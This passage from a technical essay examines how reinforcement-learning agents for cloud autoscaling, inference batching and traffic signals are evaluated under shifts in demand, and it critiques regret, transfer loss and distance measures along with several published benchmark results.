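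The surge makes regret 19 times larger although the agent behaves exactly as before. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that the agent had failed to generalise to unfamiliar demand. Expressing regret as a percentage of the best queue length is only a partial fix, because the figures still vary widely, at 20%, 100% and 9%. To tell a constant flaw from a failure to generalise, the tester has to look at the agent's behaviour, in this case by logging how much time it spends switching at each level of demand.

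Whether a longer queue reflects a harder task or a worse agent matters a good deal for judging what the agent learned, because an agent with a constant flaw may have responded to the surge just as it did to everything else. The distinction may not matter to an operator, since the queue is longer either way.

### What each yardstick hides

C\* is usually unknown outside small models, so researchers use substitutes. The next table applies the common ones to the agent from the worked example. The costs of the agent and the best policy are the ones given above, and the other costs are also invented.

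| | Training conditions | Surge | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's cost (raw score) | 12 | 26 | 6 |
| Best possible cost | 10 | 24 | 2 |
| Cost of one hand-written rule | 15 | 26 | 12 |
| Cost of the reference policy | 11 | 25 | 5 |
| Cost of an agent trained in that context | 12 | 25 | 6 |
| Agent's cost relative to the rule | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| True regret | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Regret against the reference policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
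| Transfer loss | 0% | 4% | 0% |

The raw score doesn't show how much harder the task became, but it does measure what users experience, which regret does not. If a surge builds an unavoidable backlog of 60 jobs, a perfect agent has no regret, but its users still wait several minutes. The operator needs more capacity, because a better agent would not shorten that wait.

The ratio of an agent's result to a hand-written rule's accounts for difficulty to the extent that the shift hurts the rule as much as it hurts the best policy. That condition fails in the table, where the rule's regret is 5 in training, 2 in the surge and 10 in the drop. These changes in the rule's regret cause most of the movement in the ratio, which makes the agent seem to lose its lead in the surge and excel in the drop.

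The quality of the rule matters even when researchers use the gap for training. *Automatic Curriculum Generation for Learning Adaptation in Networking* (2022) describes Genet, which looks for network conditions where the agent trails a rule-based controller by a wide margin and adds them to the agent's training. This is sound because a wide margin shows that better performance was possible. But when the researchers guided Genet with a naive rule, the trained policy could still lose to stronger rules.

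A *reference policy* stands in for the unknown best policy, which makes it a better baseline than a single rule. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki choose a new reference policy for each scenario, meaning a particular sequence of network conditions. For Sage, a learned congestion controller, they run three established controllers (Cubic, BBR and NewReno) under the same link conditions and use the one that scores highest. Each runs in its own copy of the emulated network, so its packets cannot lengthen another controller's queue.

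None of these controllers can beat the best possible policy, so regret measured against them never exceeds true regret. This makes it reliable for exposing failures. In one scenario Sage achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, so the network could have carried far more traffic than it did under Sage. Hè and colleagues therefore use regret to search for the scenarios where a controller's failure is most avoidable.

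The measure is much weaker as proof of good performance. Low measured regret may mean that the agent is good or that the reference is poor, and an agent that beats its reference has negative measured regret but may still be far from the optimum. Changes in measured regret are even less reliable. True regret equals measured regret plus the reference's own regret, so a shift that makes the reference worse can hide a decline in the agent. In the table, measured regret is 1 throughout, but true regret doubles from 2 to 4 in the drop because the reference's own regret rises from 1 to 3.

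A lower limit on the least possible waiting would put an upper limit on the agent's regret. In the 30-minute surge above, a server that cannot exceed 10 jobs a minute must accumulate at least 1,500 job-minutes of waiting on average. Random variation can only add to this, because capacity that goes unused in a quiet moment is lost. If an agent accumulates 1,800 job-minutes and the best available rule accumulates 1,700, the agent's true regret lies between 100 and 300 job-minutes. A better rule or a tighter limit would narrow this range.

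The best policy for a context may also rely on information the agent doesn't have. Suppose two contexts are identical for the first 20 minutes, after which demand surges in one and not in the other. Only the best policy for the surge context adds replicas in advance. No single agent can match the best policy in both contexts, because at minute 19 it cannot tell which one it is in. Some regret is therefore unavoidable without knowing the future. A fairer benchmark would be the best policy limited to the agent's own observations, though this is usually harder to compute.

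*Transfer loss* avoids the search for a best policy by comparing the agent with one trained by the same method in the test context. Luo and colleagues use it for traffic lights, as the percentage increase in queueing over an agent trained under the test demand. It answers a practical question, namely how much an operator would gain by retraining, but it leaves out any weakness that retraining would not cure. If both terms are costs, regret splits again:

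regret = (transferred agent − retrained agent) + (retrained agent − best policy)

Transfer loss covers only the first bracket. In the drop, an agent trained on low demand would also have a cost of 6, perhaps because the method never learns to remove its last spare replicas. Transfer loss is then zero, although the agent's cost is three times the minimum. For the same reason, transfer loss cannot rank different methods. A method with low transfer loss may have longer queues than one with high transfer loss if the second method started from a much better policy.

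Transfer loss can also make an agent look better than it is when the retrained agent is poor. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (2018) treats chance differences in arrivals as an obstacle to training, and they are likely to do more harm in a surge, where queue lengths vary more. An agent trained only in surge conditions might therefore learn badly, and one transferred from calmer conditions could match or beat it. Transfer loss would then be zero or negative even if the transferred agent were poor. Testers can check for this by training the retrained agent with several seeds until its performance levels off, and by comparing it with a strong hand-written rule.

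### Small gaps on tasks that may be easier

A study of language models shows that even a comparison with the true optimum can leave the role of task difficulty unclear. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an openly available model, to imitate optimal decisions in small simulated tasks. This is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, but the test has the same form as the traffic and capacity tests.

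In the main task, a device stores energy at a level s between 0 and 9. At each step it can work, which earns a reward of s/9 and lowers s by one with probability p, or charge, which incurs a penalty of 0.02 and raises s by one with the same probability. Training used 3,200 tasks with values of p between 0.5 and 1. The shifted test used values between 0.3 and 0.5, which makes it a test of extrapolation as the previous section uses the term.

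The score is the *optimality gap*, which is regret as a share of the best achievable reward, averaged over test tasks. Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian computed the optimum exactly for these tasks, so a weak reference policy cannot distort the results.

| Steps per episode | Gap on new tasks from the training range | Gap on shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 15% | 6% |
| 15 | 15% | 7% |

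The model came closer to the optimum outside its training range than inside it. The paper suggests that the shifted tasks may be easier, because a lower p means that the energy level changes less often. The result may therefore not reflect strong generalisation.

A small calculation from the rules of the task supports this. Suppose two steps remain, the energy level is 1 and later rewards count in full. Working twice earns (2 − p)/9 on average, while charging first and then working earns (1 + p)/9 − 0.02. Charging first is better only if p is above 0.59. In the training range, the right decision therefore depends on p, and the model has to infer from its input which kind of task it faces. In the shifted range, working is always better. This covers only one situation, and longer episodes contain many others, but it shows how a shift can take a task outside the training range while removing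 a difficult choice.

The gap compares the model with the best policy in the same task, so it accounts for changes in the best achievable reward but not for changes in how easy mistakes are to make or how much they reduce reward. The wasteful server had the same problem in the opposite direction, since the surge made an unchanged flaw reduce reward by more.

Measuring a random policy's gap on the shifted tasks would help show whether those tasks are easier. In the training range, a random policy had gaps of 58%, 50% and 46% at the three episode lengths, but the shifted comparison covers only the fine-tuned model. At 15 steps, the model's gap was 15% in the training range, about a third of the random policy's 46%, and 7% on the shifted tasks. If the random policy's gap on the shifted tasks were about 22%, the model's would again be about a third of it, and easier tasks could explain all of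 the apparent improvement. If the random policy's gap stayed near 46%, that explanation would be much less convincing.

The test is not strictly zero-shot either, because the model reads two demonstrations of the optimal policy in the same task before acting. For episodes of five steps, replacing these with demonstrations of random behaviour raised the gap from about 3% to about 20%. An autoscaler facing its first surge would have no demonstrations of optimal behaviour.

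In a second experiment, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian trained the model with a faulty sensor that reported the correct energy level 80% of the time. They then tested it with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 90%, and the gap to the optimal policy stayed at around 10% in every case. But the optimal policy relies on the same sensor, and less accurate readings can only lower its reward or leave it unchanged. The steady gap therefore shows that the model stayed about as close to optimal when the sensor got worse, but its reward may still have fallen.

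## Surges in cloud autoscaling: a close reading of one benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' simulated autoscaler is part of RLScale-Bench, a benchmark they built to find out when reinforcement learning beats a sensible hand-written rule. The experiment avoids several common faults by giving every algorithm the same network, training budget and number of seeds, and by comparing them with the standard Kubernetes rule. Zhang and colleagues also publish enough detail for readers to check their conclusions about surges, and some of those conclusions do not follow from the results.

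Zhang and colleagues trained all six algorithms on the benchmark's "variable" workload, a random walk between 30 and 250 requests a minute. They then froze the policies and ran them on that workload and five others. PPO, A2C and DQN choose directly among the five possible changes in the replica count. SAC, TD3 and DDPG output a number between −1 and 1, a range the benchmark divides into five equal bins, one for each action.

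Of the five other workloads, the constant, periodic and ramp workloads stay within the trained range and change slowly or not at all, so they test interpolation. Only the bursty workload exceeds the trained range, with random spikes of up to 300 requests a minute, 20% above the trained maximum. The flash workload, the jump from 80 to 240 and back, is new only in how fast the load changes.

### The Kubernetes rule in a surge

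Two formulas from the simulator are enough to follow the Kubernetes rule, which aims for 70% utilisation, through the flash workload. If each replica receives x requests a minute, then

processor utilisation (%) = 5 + 0.7x

95th-percentile latency (ms) = 50 + 0.08x^1.5

Under overload the simulator adds a further latency penalty that grows exponentially, though Zhang and colleagues do not give its formula. The agent's utilisation reading stops at 100%, and in the table the rule is assumed to get the same reading.

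| Step | Requests a minute | Replicas | Utilisation | Latency | Rule's next count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 80 | 1 | 61% | 107 ms | 1 |
| First step of the surge | 240 | 1 | 100% (173% uncapped) | 347 ms plus penalty | 2 |
| Second step | 240 | 2 | 89% | 155 ms | 3 |
| Third step | 240 | 3 | 61% | 107 ms | 3 |

The rule reacts only after the surge has arrived, so for a 15-second step a single replica has far more work than it can handle. The second replica ends the overload, and the third brings utilisation back under the target. When demand falls to 80 again, the rule cuts the replicas to two and then to one, so within 30 seconds the service is as exposed to a surge as before.

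Kubernetes' own rule removes replicas more slowly than the benchmark's formula. According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* documentation, the controller scales down to the highest count it has recommended in the past five minutes, and it ignores deviations of less than 10% from the target. The benchmark's formula has neither feature. The five-minute window would matter most on bursty traffic, because replicas added for one spike would still be running if another followed soon after. Operators would pay for more replicas and probably see fewer violations.

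Zhang and colleagues call their rule "calibrated", meaning that its settings match production practice. They do not report a search for the best target. They describe 70% as the production default, whereas the Kubernetes API reference gives 80% as the default when the operator sets no metric. The choice matters even in steady traffic. At 100 requests a minute, one replica runs at 75%, so the rule adds a second replica with a 70% target but not with an 80% target.

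### Costs and violations

The next table gives the results for the rule and for PPO and SAC, the two agents Zhang and colleagues base most of their argument on. Costs are in thousandths of a dollar per run, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over the five training seeds.

| Workload | Cost: rule / PPO / SAC | Violations: rule | Violations: PPO | Violations: SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
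| Variable, 30–250 (training) | 3.2 / 3.6 / 4.1 | 10.8 | 12.6 ± 12.8 | 1.9 ± 2.5 |
| Constant, about 100 | 2.2 / 3.1 / 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Periodic, 50–200 | 2.5 / 3.4 / 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp, 50 rising to 250 | 3.3 / 3.9 / 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bursty, 50–300 | 2.5 / 3.1 / 3.7 | 30.0 | 13.7 ± 5.6 | 8.1 ± 7.5 |
| Flash, 80 to 240 to 80 | 2.1 / 3.0 / 3.9 | 15.0 | 19.1 ± 17.8 | 18.9 ± 24.6 |

The rule is cheaper than both agents on every workload. On bursty traffic it also has the most violations: PPO had 54% fewer for 24% more money, and SAC had 73% fewer for 48% more. On the flash workload, the rule's 15.0 violations are the lowest of any controller in the benchmark, although according to the abstract it trails the best agents there. Results on flash vary so much between seeds that the agents may be no worse than the rule on violations, but there is no evidence that they are better.

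The rule's standard deviation is zero in every cell. Zhang and colleagues ran it five times per workload with what they describe as different random noise, so the identical results suggest that all five runs replayed the same arrivals. If so, "bursty" refers to a single sequence of spikes, and the ± figures measure how much the trained policies differ from each other, not how any of them would perform if the spikes came at different times.

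### Did PPO fail to extrapolate?

Zhang and colleagues conclude from PPO's 13.7 and 19.1 violations that the policy "fails to extrapolate" to traffic it did not see in training. They contrast these figures with its zero violations on the constant, periodic and ramp workloads. The more relevant comparison is with the 12.6 violations PPO had on the variable workload, which it trained on.

The increase from 12.6 to 13.7 is small compared with the variation between seeds. If we treat the two averages as independent, the difference of 1.1 has a standard error of about 6.3. For flash, the difference is 6.5 and the standard error is about 9.8. The same five policies ran on all the workloads, so a better analysis would compare each policy with itself, which could reveal a consistent decline that does not show up in the averages. Zhang and colleagues publish only the averages, so their data neither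 establish a failure to extrapolate nor rule one out.

The pattern is also the opposite of what their explanation would lead us to expect. Flash stays inside the trained range and bursty leaves it, yet PPO's average is higher on flash. Compared with the rule, PPO was slightly worse on its training workload (12.6 against 10.8) and much better on bursty, the only workload that exceeded the trained range. That reversal is partly due to the rule's violations nearly tripling, but it is hard to reconcile with an agent that copes only with familiar levels of demand.

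PPO's zero violations on constant traffic are almost no evidence of its ability, because a controller that picks its actions at random had only 0.1 there. But the random controller had 152.3 violations on the periodic workload and 216.2 on the ramp workload, so PPO's zeros on those two show that it can follow gradual changes it did not train on.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the agents' better results on bursty traffic to "proactive scaling" learned from experience. But the spikes follow a Poisson process, so the time since the last spike gives no information about when the next will come, and no controller could learn to predict them. An agent can only keep spare replicas running at all times or respond faster once a spike starts. It can respond faster because it may add two replicas at once, while the rule adds only one when a single replica is at 100% utilization. PPO averaged about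 2.8 replicas on this workload and the rule about 2.3, so spare capacity probably accounts for at least part of the performance gap. Logging the replica count just before each spike would show how much.

### The "transfer tax"

SAC had fewer violations than PPO on the variable and bursty workloads but ran more replicas on all six. Zhang and colleagues call this trade-off a *transfer tax*, meaning that algorithms that generalise well use extra resources. They argue that the rule avoids this tax because it never trained on any distribution and so cannot overfit.

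SAC's extra spending comes from a policy that was more cautious everywhere, though, not from transfer. SAC already cost 14% more than PPO on the training workload, and it cost 19% more on bursty traffic. The benchmark includes no agents trained on the bursty workload, so the transfer loss there is unknown.

Shifts also affect the rule. It has no violations on three workloads, 10.8 on the variable workload and 30.0 on bursty traffic. Even the increase from the variable workload to bursty traffic is far larger than PPO's. The rule has no training data, but its design still assumes that demand changes little within 15 seconds and that a 30% margin will absorb any change. A spike from 50 to 300 breaks both assumptions.

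Among the six learning algorithms, SAC had the fewest violations on the training workload, and it had or tied for the fewest on each of the other five workloads. This does not fit the related claim that the best algorithm on the training workload is unlikely to remain best after a shift. Zhang and colleagues rank SAC fourth on the ramp workload, but its score there was zero, the same as PPO's and the rule's. The rule does fall from first place to last among the five controllers they rank when traffic is bursty.

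### Units that do not add up

The benchmark defines a violation as a step, so a 240-step episode cannot contain more than 240 violations. DDPG's published figures exceed this limit, at 300.0 on flash, 753.5 on periodic, 791.9 on variable and 988.6 on ramp. The rule's reported average on the variable workload is 10.8 with a standard deviation of 0.0, but five whole numbers that average 10.8 cannot all be equal. Either each run's figure is an average over several episodes, which would not explain the totals above 240, or the table's figures are not counts of steps.

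The violation figures may be in seconds. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so a value of 988.6 is possible. The rule's 15.0 on flash would then be exactly one 15-second step, as the worked example predicts. Other figures fit less well. DDPG's single replica would have been in violation for 300 seconds, which implies a surge of about five minutes. The rule should then have averaged about 1.2 replicas over the hour, but its published cost implies nearly two.

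The costs are off by a much larger factor. At the stated price of $0.01 per replica per step, one replica costs $2.40 for the hour. According to the appendix, this price approximates a cloud price of $0.04 an hour, which is 60 times lower. The table lists a cost of $0.0011 for DDPG, which always ran one replica. Percentage comparisons of cost are still sound because the published costs are almost exactly proportional to the number of replicas, at about $0.0011 each.

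Percentage comparisons of violations also hold if the unit is the same throughout, but weighing violations against cost requires knowing whether the table counts steps or seconds. The training reward penalizes each replica by 0.01 per step and each violation by 1, so on bursty traffic the replica penalty is about 6.8 for PPO and 5.5 for the rule. If the table counts steps, adding the violations gives totals of 20.5 for PPO and 35.5 for the rule, so PPO does much better. If it counts seconds, PPO's violations last less than one step on average and the rule's last two. The totals are then 7.7 and 7.5, so the two controllers are roughly level by the measure PPO was trained on.

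### Three replicas, all the time

The benchmark has no baseline controller that keeps the number of replicas fixed, but the formulas above indicate how one would perform. With three replicas, the highest demand in any workload, 300 requests a minute, would put 100 requests a minute on each. Utilisation would then be 75% and latency 130 milliseconds, well below the 500-millisecond limit. DDPG's runs support this calculation, because its single replica handled the constant workload, also about 100 requests a minute, with a reported 0.9 violations.

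A fixed count of three replicas should therefore have almost no violations on any of the six workloads. SAC averaged between 3.19 and 3.78 replicas, so the fixed controller would have used fewer replicas than SAC on all six, with fewer violations wherever SAC had any. PPO ran slightly fewer than three replicas on some workloads and more on others. On its training workload, it ran about 3.2 and still had 12.6 violations.

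The lowest achievable number of violations is about zero in every context, so PPO could have avoided nearly all of its violations, both in training and in the surges. An agent that does worse than a constant on its own training workload has not finished learning that workload. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that 50,000 steps is a modest amount of training and that more might narrow the gaps between algorithms. Until someone trains these agents for longer, their violations in a surge are weak evidence about generalisation, because the agents had the same shortcomings before the shift.

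Two of the five TD3 policies seem to have ended up running the maximum of ten replicas at all times by accident. TD3's average violations are 60% of DDPG's on every workload, and its standard deviations match what three policies with DDPG's score and two with zero would produce. Its average cost is the same on every workload and corresponds to about 4.6 replicas, the average for three policies stuck at one replica and two stuck at ten. Zhang and colleagues describe the better TD3 seeds as functional, but if this reconstruction is right, those two policies had no violations under any shift in the benchmark because they ran the maximum number of replicas regardless of traffic.

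The evidence supports narrower conclusions than the published ones. The rule uses fewer replicas on average than PPO, SAC, DQN or A2C on all six workloads. DDPG costs even less, and on constant traffic its single replica was good value at half the rule's cost. PPO and SAC had fewer violations than the stated version of the rule on one bursty trace, by margins too large for the choice of seeds to explain. Both also handled gradual changes within the trained range. It remains unknown whether either agent learned anything about surges beyond keeping some capacity in reserve.

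### A batching agent that matched a fixed batch

In a second study, *Adaptive Inference Batching using Policy Gradients*, Sharifullin (2026) draws a more favourable conclusion about generalisation, though the result is, if anything, harder to interpret. Sharifullin trained an agent to group requests into batches for a machine-learning model running on a graphics processor (GPU). Processing a batch takes 2 milliseconds of overhead plus a fixed time per request, about 5 milliseconds for the image classifier ResNet-50 and 20 for the language model GPT-2. Large batches spread the overhead over more requests, but the first request has to wait while the batch fills. At each step the agent either waits or sends a batch of up to 32 requests, and its reward rises with throughput and falls with latency.

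Sharifullin reports training the agent on Poisson arrivals averaging 10 requests a second. The tests used traffic that switches between 0 and 100 requests a second and a recorded trace from Azure Functions, Microsoft's service for running short programs on demand. The baseline always uses batches of eight, a size Sharifullin chose by searching over alternatives.

| Traffic | Fixed batch of 8 | Agent | Difference |
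|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 10 a second | 254.03 | 254.30 | +0.1% |
| Bursts, 0 or 100 a second | 329.91 | 333.26 | +1.0% |
| Recorded trace | 86.89 | 87.11 | +0.2% |

The agent's reward rose by 31% in the bursts and fell by 66% on the trace. The fixed batch's reward changed by almost the same amounts, so these swings come from the traffic. Sharifullin infers from this close match that the policy generalised well and relies on the current state of the queue and processor instead of memorised arrival patterns.

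A fixed batch size, which cannot adapt, did as well as the agent. An agent that had only learned to send batches of about eight would produce the same results. Sharifullin writes that the agent quickly converges to the static baseline in these scenarios because throughput dominates the reward. A record of the batch sizes the agent chose at different queue lengths would show whether it was adapting or imitating the fixed policy.

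The inference about memorised patterns has another weakness. The agent's inputs are the queue length, the time since the last batch, the type of the next request and whether each processor is busy. Because these inputs include no history of arrivals and the network has no memory, the policy had to rely on the current state regardless of what it learned.

The choice of batching policy may also have made little difference during the bursts. Sharifullin does not specify which model these tests used. If the requests are for ResNet-50, the processor can serve about 143 a second one at a time, so a burst of 100 a second doesn't overload it even without batching. If they are for GPT-2, the processor cannot reach 50 a second even with the largest batches. The queue, which holds at most 100 requests, then fills in about two seconds, and the system drops the excess under any policy.

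The burst and trace results may not be zero-shot. According to the text, the agent trained only on Poisson arrivals, but the paper also plots training progress separately for each scenario, which suggests that agents trained on the bursts and the trace as well. The paper gives neither the number of training seeds nor any measure of spread, so readers cannot tell whether the 1% lead is more than chance. *KIS-S* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier autoscaler, is a clearer case of testing on traffic seen in training. It reports that its agent generalises across four traffic patterns without retraining, but training had cycled through all four, and one of the agent's inputs was a label identifying the current pattern. The traffic was therefore in distribution, and "without retraining" refers to the move from the simulator to a real cluster.

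In another experiment, Sharifullin's agent also decided which of several processors should take each batch, and there it did learn something substantial. Half of the requests were fast and half slow, and the agent learned to send the two kinds to different processors so that fast requests no longer waited behind slow ones. It scored 910.5, compared with 612.8 for a rule that picks the shortest queue and 203.2 for one that takes the processors in turn. Sharifullin evaluated it only on the mix it had trained on. A test with 90% fast requests would have shown more about what it learned, because a processor set aside for slow requests would then be idle much of the time, as the reserved server was in Mao's load-balancing experiment when the mix of jobs changed.

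## Demand changes at road junctions

An autoscaler can handle most surges by keeping one or two spare replicas, but a traffic signal cannot hold green time in reserve. When demand changes at a junction, the controller often has to reallocate green time, so a frozen policy is less likely to pass a test simply by acting conservatively.

Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues describe a typical controller in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*. Their agent observes the number of vehicles in each approach lane and how long each current green has lasted. It then chooses one of eight pairs of compatible movements to go next, within limits on minimum green and clearance time. Its reward decreases with the delay of every vehicle on the approaches. The agent does not observe how many vehicles will arrive in the next few minutes. As Taschin, Lazraq and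 colleagues (2025) point out in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, quite different traffic can therefore follow the same vehicle counts after demand changes. For example, a policy that has learned to expect a lull after a short eastbound queue may end the green just as a platoon arrives.

### Volume, split and timing

Suppose two roads cross, and each can let through 1,800 vehicles an hour while its light is green. The signal repeats every 100 seconds. Clearing the junction between greens takes 10 seconds of each cycle, which leaves 90 for the two roads to share. The north–south road carries 900 vehicles an hour and the east–west road 450, so they need at least 50 and 25 seconds of green per cycle. Dividing the 90 seconds in the same proportion gives them 60 and 30, which is more than each needs.

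Swapping the two flows leaves the total at 1,350 vehicles an hour, but the junction now needs the opposite signal plan. The east–west road needs 50 seconds of green and gets 30, enough for only 540 vehicles an hour. Its queue grows by 360 vehicles an hour while much of the north–south green goes unused.

Volume can also change while the traffic split stays the same. If both flows rise by 20%, the roads need 60 and 30 seconds, which uses all the available green time, and the queues no longer settle to an average length. The green proportions are still right, but a longer cycle would help because clearance would take a smaller share of it. A 150-second cycle leaves 93% of the time for green instead of 90%. *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (2026) makes the same distinction, with volume determining the load and cycle length, and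 turning ratios (the shares of vehicles that turn or go straight) determining the split of green.

The third kind of change is in timing. Suppose the original flows return, but all 450 east–west vehicles arrive in the first half-hour. The hourly count is unchanged, but vehicles arrive at a rate of 900 an hour and the plan clears only 540, so a queue of 180 builds up and takes another 20 minutes to disappear.

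The split of traffic between movements at a junction can change a lot on an ordinary day, even when the total changes little. In one of their tests, Taschin and colleagues use counts from a junction in Orem, Utah, where the eight movements add up to 1,236 vehicles in the morning peak hour and 1,286 at midday (the published midday total, 1,251, does not match the sum of the movements). Between the two hours, one movement grew from 65 vehicles to 288 and another shrank from 218 to 101.

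### One training pattern or three

Kwesiga and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of training regimes. They trained two models with the same PPO algorithm on the same simulated junction, for up to 5,000 one-hour episodes. Model I trained on one origin–destination pattern, A, which lists how many vehicles an hour travel from each approach to each exit. Only the random arrivals varied between episodes. Model II learned from the pooled experience of patterns A, B and C, which ran at the same time in separate copies of the simulator. Patterns D, E and F appeared only in the tests.

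Kwesiga and colleagues compared the frozen agents with vehicle-actuated control, whose timings they re-optimised for every test pattern. Those timings were tuned using information about the test demand that the agents lacked, so beating this comparator is more impressive than beating an untuned rule.

On pattern A, both models reduced the average delay of each of the eight movements, by 11% to 32%. The unweighted average of the eight reductions is 24.1% for Model I and 22.7% for Model II. Model II was presumably trained about a third as much on this pattern, so the wider training reduced its performance here only slightly.

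Kwesiga and colleagues chose dissimilar test patterns using the structural similarity index, a measure from image processing, which they subtracted from 1 so that identical patterns score 0. The index compares the averages, spread and correlation of two tables of numbers, so it can respond to the total volume of traffic as well as to how that volume is split.

| Test pattern | Distance from A, Model I's only pattern | Distance from the nearest of A, B and C | Result |
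|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Models about equal; both beat actuated control on most movements |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | Model II better on the busier movements |
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | Model II beat actuated control on most movements; Model I did worse than it on two eastbound movements |

Kwesiga and colleagues credit Model II's results to the diversity of its training, but a simpler explanation could be that adding B and C brought the training traffic closer to the tests. The added patterns hardly reduced the distance to E, and the two models performed alike there. Model II may still have learned something general about sharing green time. Training a model on B alone would help to decide between these explanations, since B is as close to D as anything in Model II's training. D and F are also near-duplicates, with a distance of 0.103, so the three tests provide little more evidence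 than two would.

The abstract's claim that Model II is consistently better than actuated control is a little too strong. On pattern D, Model II's delays were slightly longer than actuated control's for two left turns that carried 60 vehicles an hour each. Kwesiga and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which adds up delay over the whole junction and so gives light movements little weight. They also kept demand in every pattern between 0.5 and 1.05 times the junction's capacity. Below that range, minimum green times determine the signal timing, and well above it, most greens run to their maximum under any controller. The range is a sensible choice for showing differences between controllers, but the results do not cover severe surges or very quiet hours.

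### Distance as a predictor of loss

If distance from the training traffic predicted how badly an agent would do, an operator could check it before trusting the agent with new demand. Taschin and colleagues test this idea with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance. They first turn the vehicle count n(i) of each movement into a share of the total:

P(i) = n(i) / Σ n(j), summed over all movements j

D = Σ P_train(i) × log( P_train(i) / P_test(i) ), summed over all movements i

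The distance D is zero if every movement has the same share in training and test, and it is large if movements that were common in training become rare. With natural logarithms, swapping the two flows in the example above gives ⅔ ln 2 − ⅓ ln 2, or 0.23. D depends only on these shares, so it does not measure changes in volume or timing. It is zero for the half-hour rush and for the 20% rise on both roads, even though that rise used up all the spare green time.

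The main experiment used one simulated junction and 25 training scenarios, which varied five base traffic patterns by up to 20%. Three test scenarios changed the traffic split further, while two others kept it closer to training but raised the total volume by 30%. Taschin and colleagues mainly evaluated MetaLight, which prepares a network for quick retraining and then updates it with data from the test scenario, so its results are not zero-shot. They also tested a frozen agent. The table gives average travel times in seconds, with percentages comparing them to those of an agent trained for that scenario.

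| Scenario | Main change | Trained for the scenario | MetaLight, after adapting | Frozen agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | split | 79 | 97 (+22%) | 85 (+7%) |
| 2 | split | 85 | 96 (+12%) | 83 (−2%) |
| 3 | split | 96 | 101 (+5%) | 106 (+10%) |
| 4 | volume | 110 | 116 (+5%) | 124 (+12%) |
| 5 | volume | 147 | 153 (+4%) | 245 (+66%) |

Taschin and colleagues conclude that performance clearly worsens with KL distance for both the frozen agent and MetaLight. MetaLight's results fit this conclusion, since its two large losses both follow changes in the traffic split. But the frozen agent's largest loss by far came in a scenario designed around extra volume, which the distance ignores. It is hard to be more definite because the text describes this agent as trained for Scenario 1, where it should then have had no loss. If it did train on only one scenario, Scenario 5 may also have changed its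 traffic split considerably.

Five scenarios are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Taschin and colleagues report no coefficient, but even if it were 0.9, the usual 95% interval for five independent points would run from about 0.09 to 0.99, or from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one.

Their test on the Orem data shows that such a relationship can be fragile. They trained agents on the morning or midday traffic and tested them on the other hours. The distances below are calculated from the published counts, assuming that the results list the hours in the same order.

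| Training → test | Change in volume | KL distance | Frozen agent (seconds) | Trained for the test hour (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midday → evening | +53% | 0.08 | 85 | 89 |
| Morning → midday | +4% | 0.16 | 71 | 82 |
| Midday → morning | −4% | 0.20 | 77 | 65 |
| Morning → evening | +60% | 0.21 | 102 | 87 |

The results are compatible with KL distance having some predictive value for changes of split, but they do not support a threshold below which an operator could consider the agent safe. The frozen agent lost 17% to 18% in the two most distant tests and nothing in the two nearer ones, one of which added 50% more traffic. However, the last column is unstable. For the same midday traffic, the agent supposedly trained for it took 82 seconds in one experiment and 62 in the other, and for the morning traffic it took 76 and 65. If each frozen agent is compared with the reference from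 the other experiment, the four changes become −2%, +15%, +1% and +15%, which no longer follow the order of KL distance.

### More traffic with the same split

Luo and colleagues tested changes in total demand, which KL distance does not measure. They multiplied all flows through their 28-junction network by 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0, giving totals from 6,350 to 12,700 vehicles an hour. Each flow's share of the total stays the same, so the KL distance between any two levels is zero.

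Luo and colleagues trained three kinds of agent at each demand level and tested each one at the other two levels. IPPO, a form of PPO with one agent per junction, decides every five seconds whether to keep the current green or switch to the next. GAT-IPPO also uses information from neighbouring junctions. In SelectLight, their proposed method, an optimiser predicts traffic two minutes ahead and draws up as many as 25 feasible signal plans, and the learned policy then picks one of them. The table gives the transfer loss, which is the extra queueing compared with an agent trained by the same method at the test level. The losses are calculated here from the published averages.

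| Training → test level | SelectLight | GAT-IPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 → 1.5 | 1.8% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| 1.5 → 2.0 | 3.4% | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| 1.0 → 2.0 | 9.7% | 26.2% | 67.1% |
| 1.5 → 1.0 | 0.2% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| 2.0 → 1.5 | 2.3% | 5.2% | 7.7% |
| 2.0 → 1.0 | 3.3% | 9.3% | 10.4% |

For one-step moves, direction made no consistent difference. SelectLight lost more going up, GAT-IPPO lost more going down, and IPPO lost more going up in one case and more going down in the other. For the full move between 1.0 and 2.0, all three lost more going up than down, about three times as much for SelectLight and GAT-IPPO and more than six times as much for IPPO.

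Part of that asymmetry probably comes from congestion. At level 1.0, the busiest junction uses 63% of its capacity by a standard engineering measure, so doubling the demand is likely to take it past 100%, where the same small waste of green time produces a much longer queue. But congestion cannot explain all of the asymmetry, because IPPO agents trained at 1.0 and at 1.5 faced the same traffic at 2.0, and their losses were 67.1% and 5.8%. The agent trained at 1.0 must have been worse at controlling heavy traffic. Training at 1.5 seems to have prevented most of that loss, even though every junction is still below capacity at that level by the same measure.

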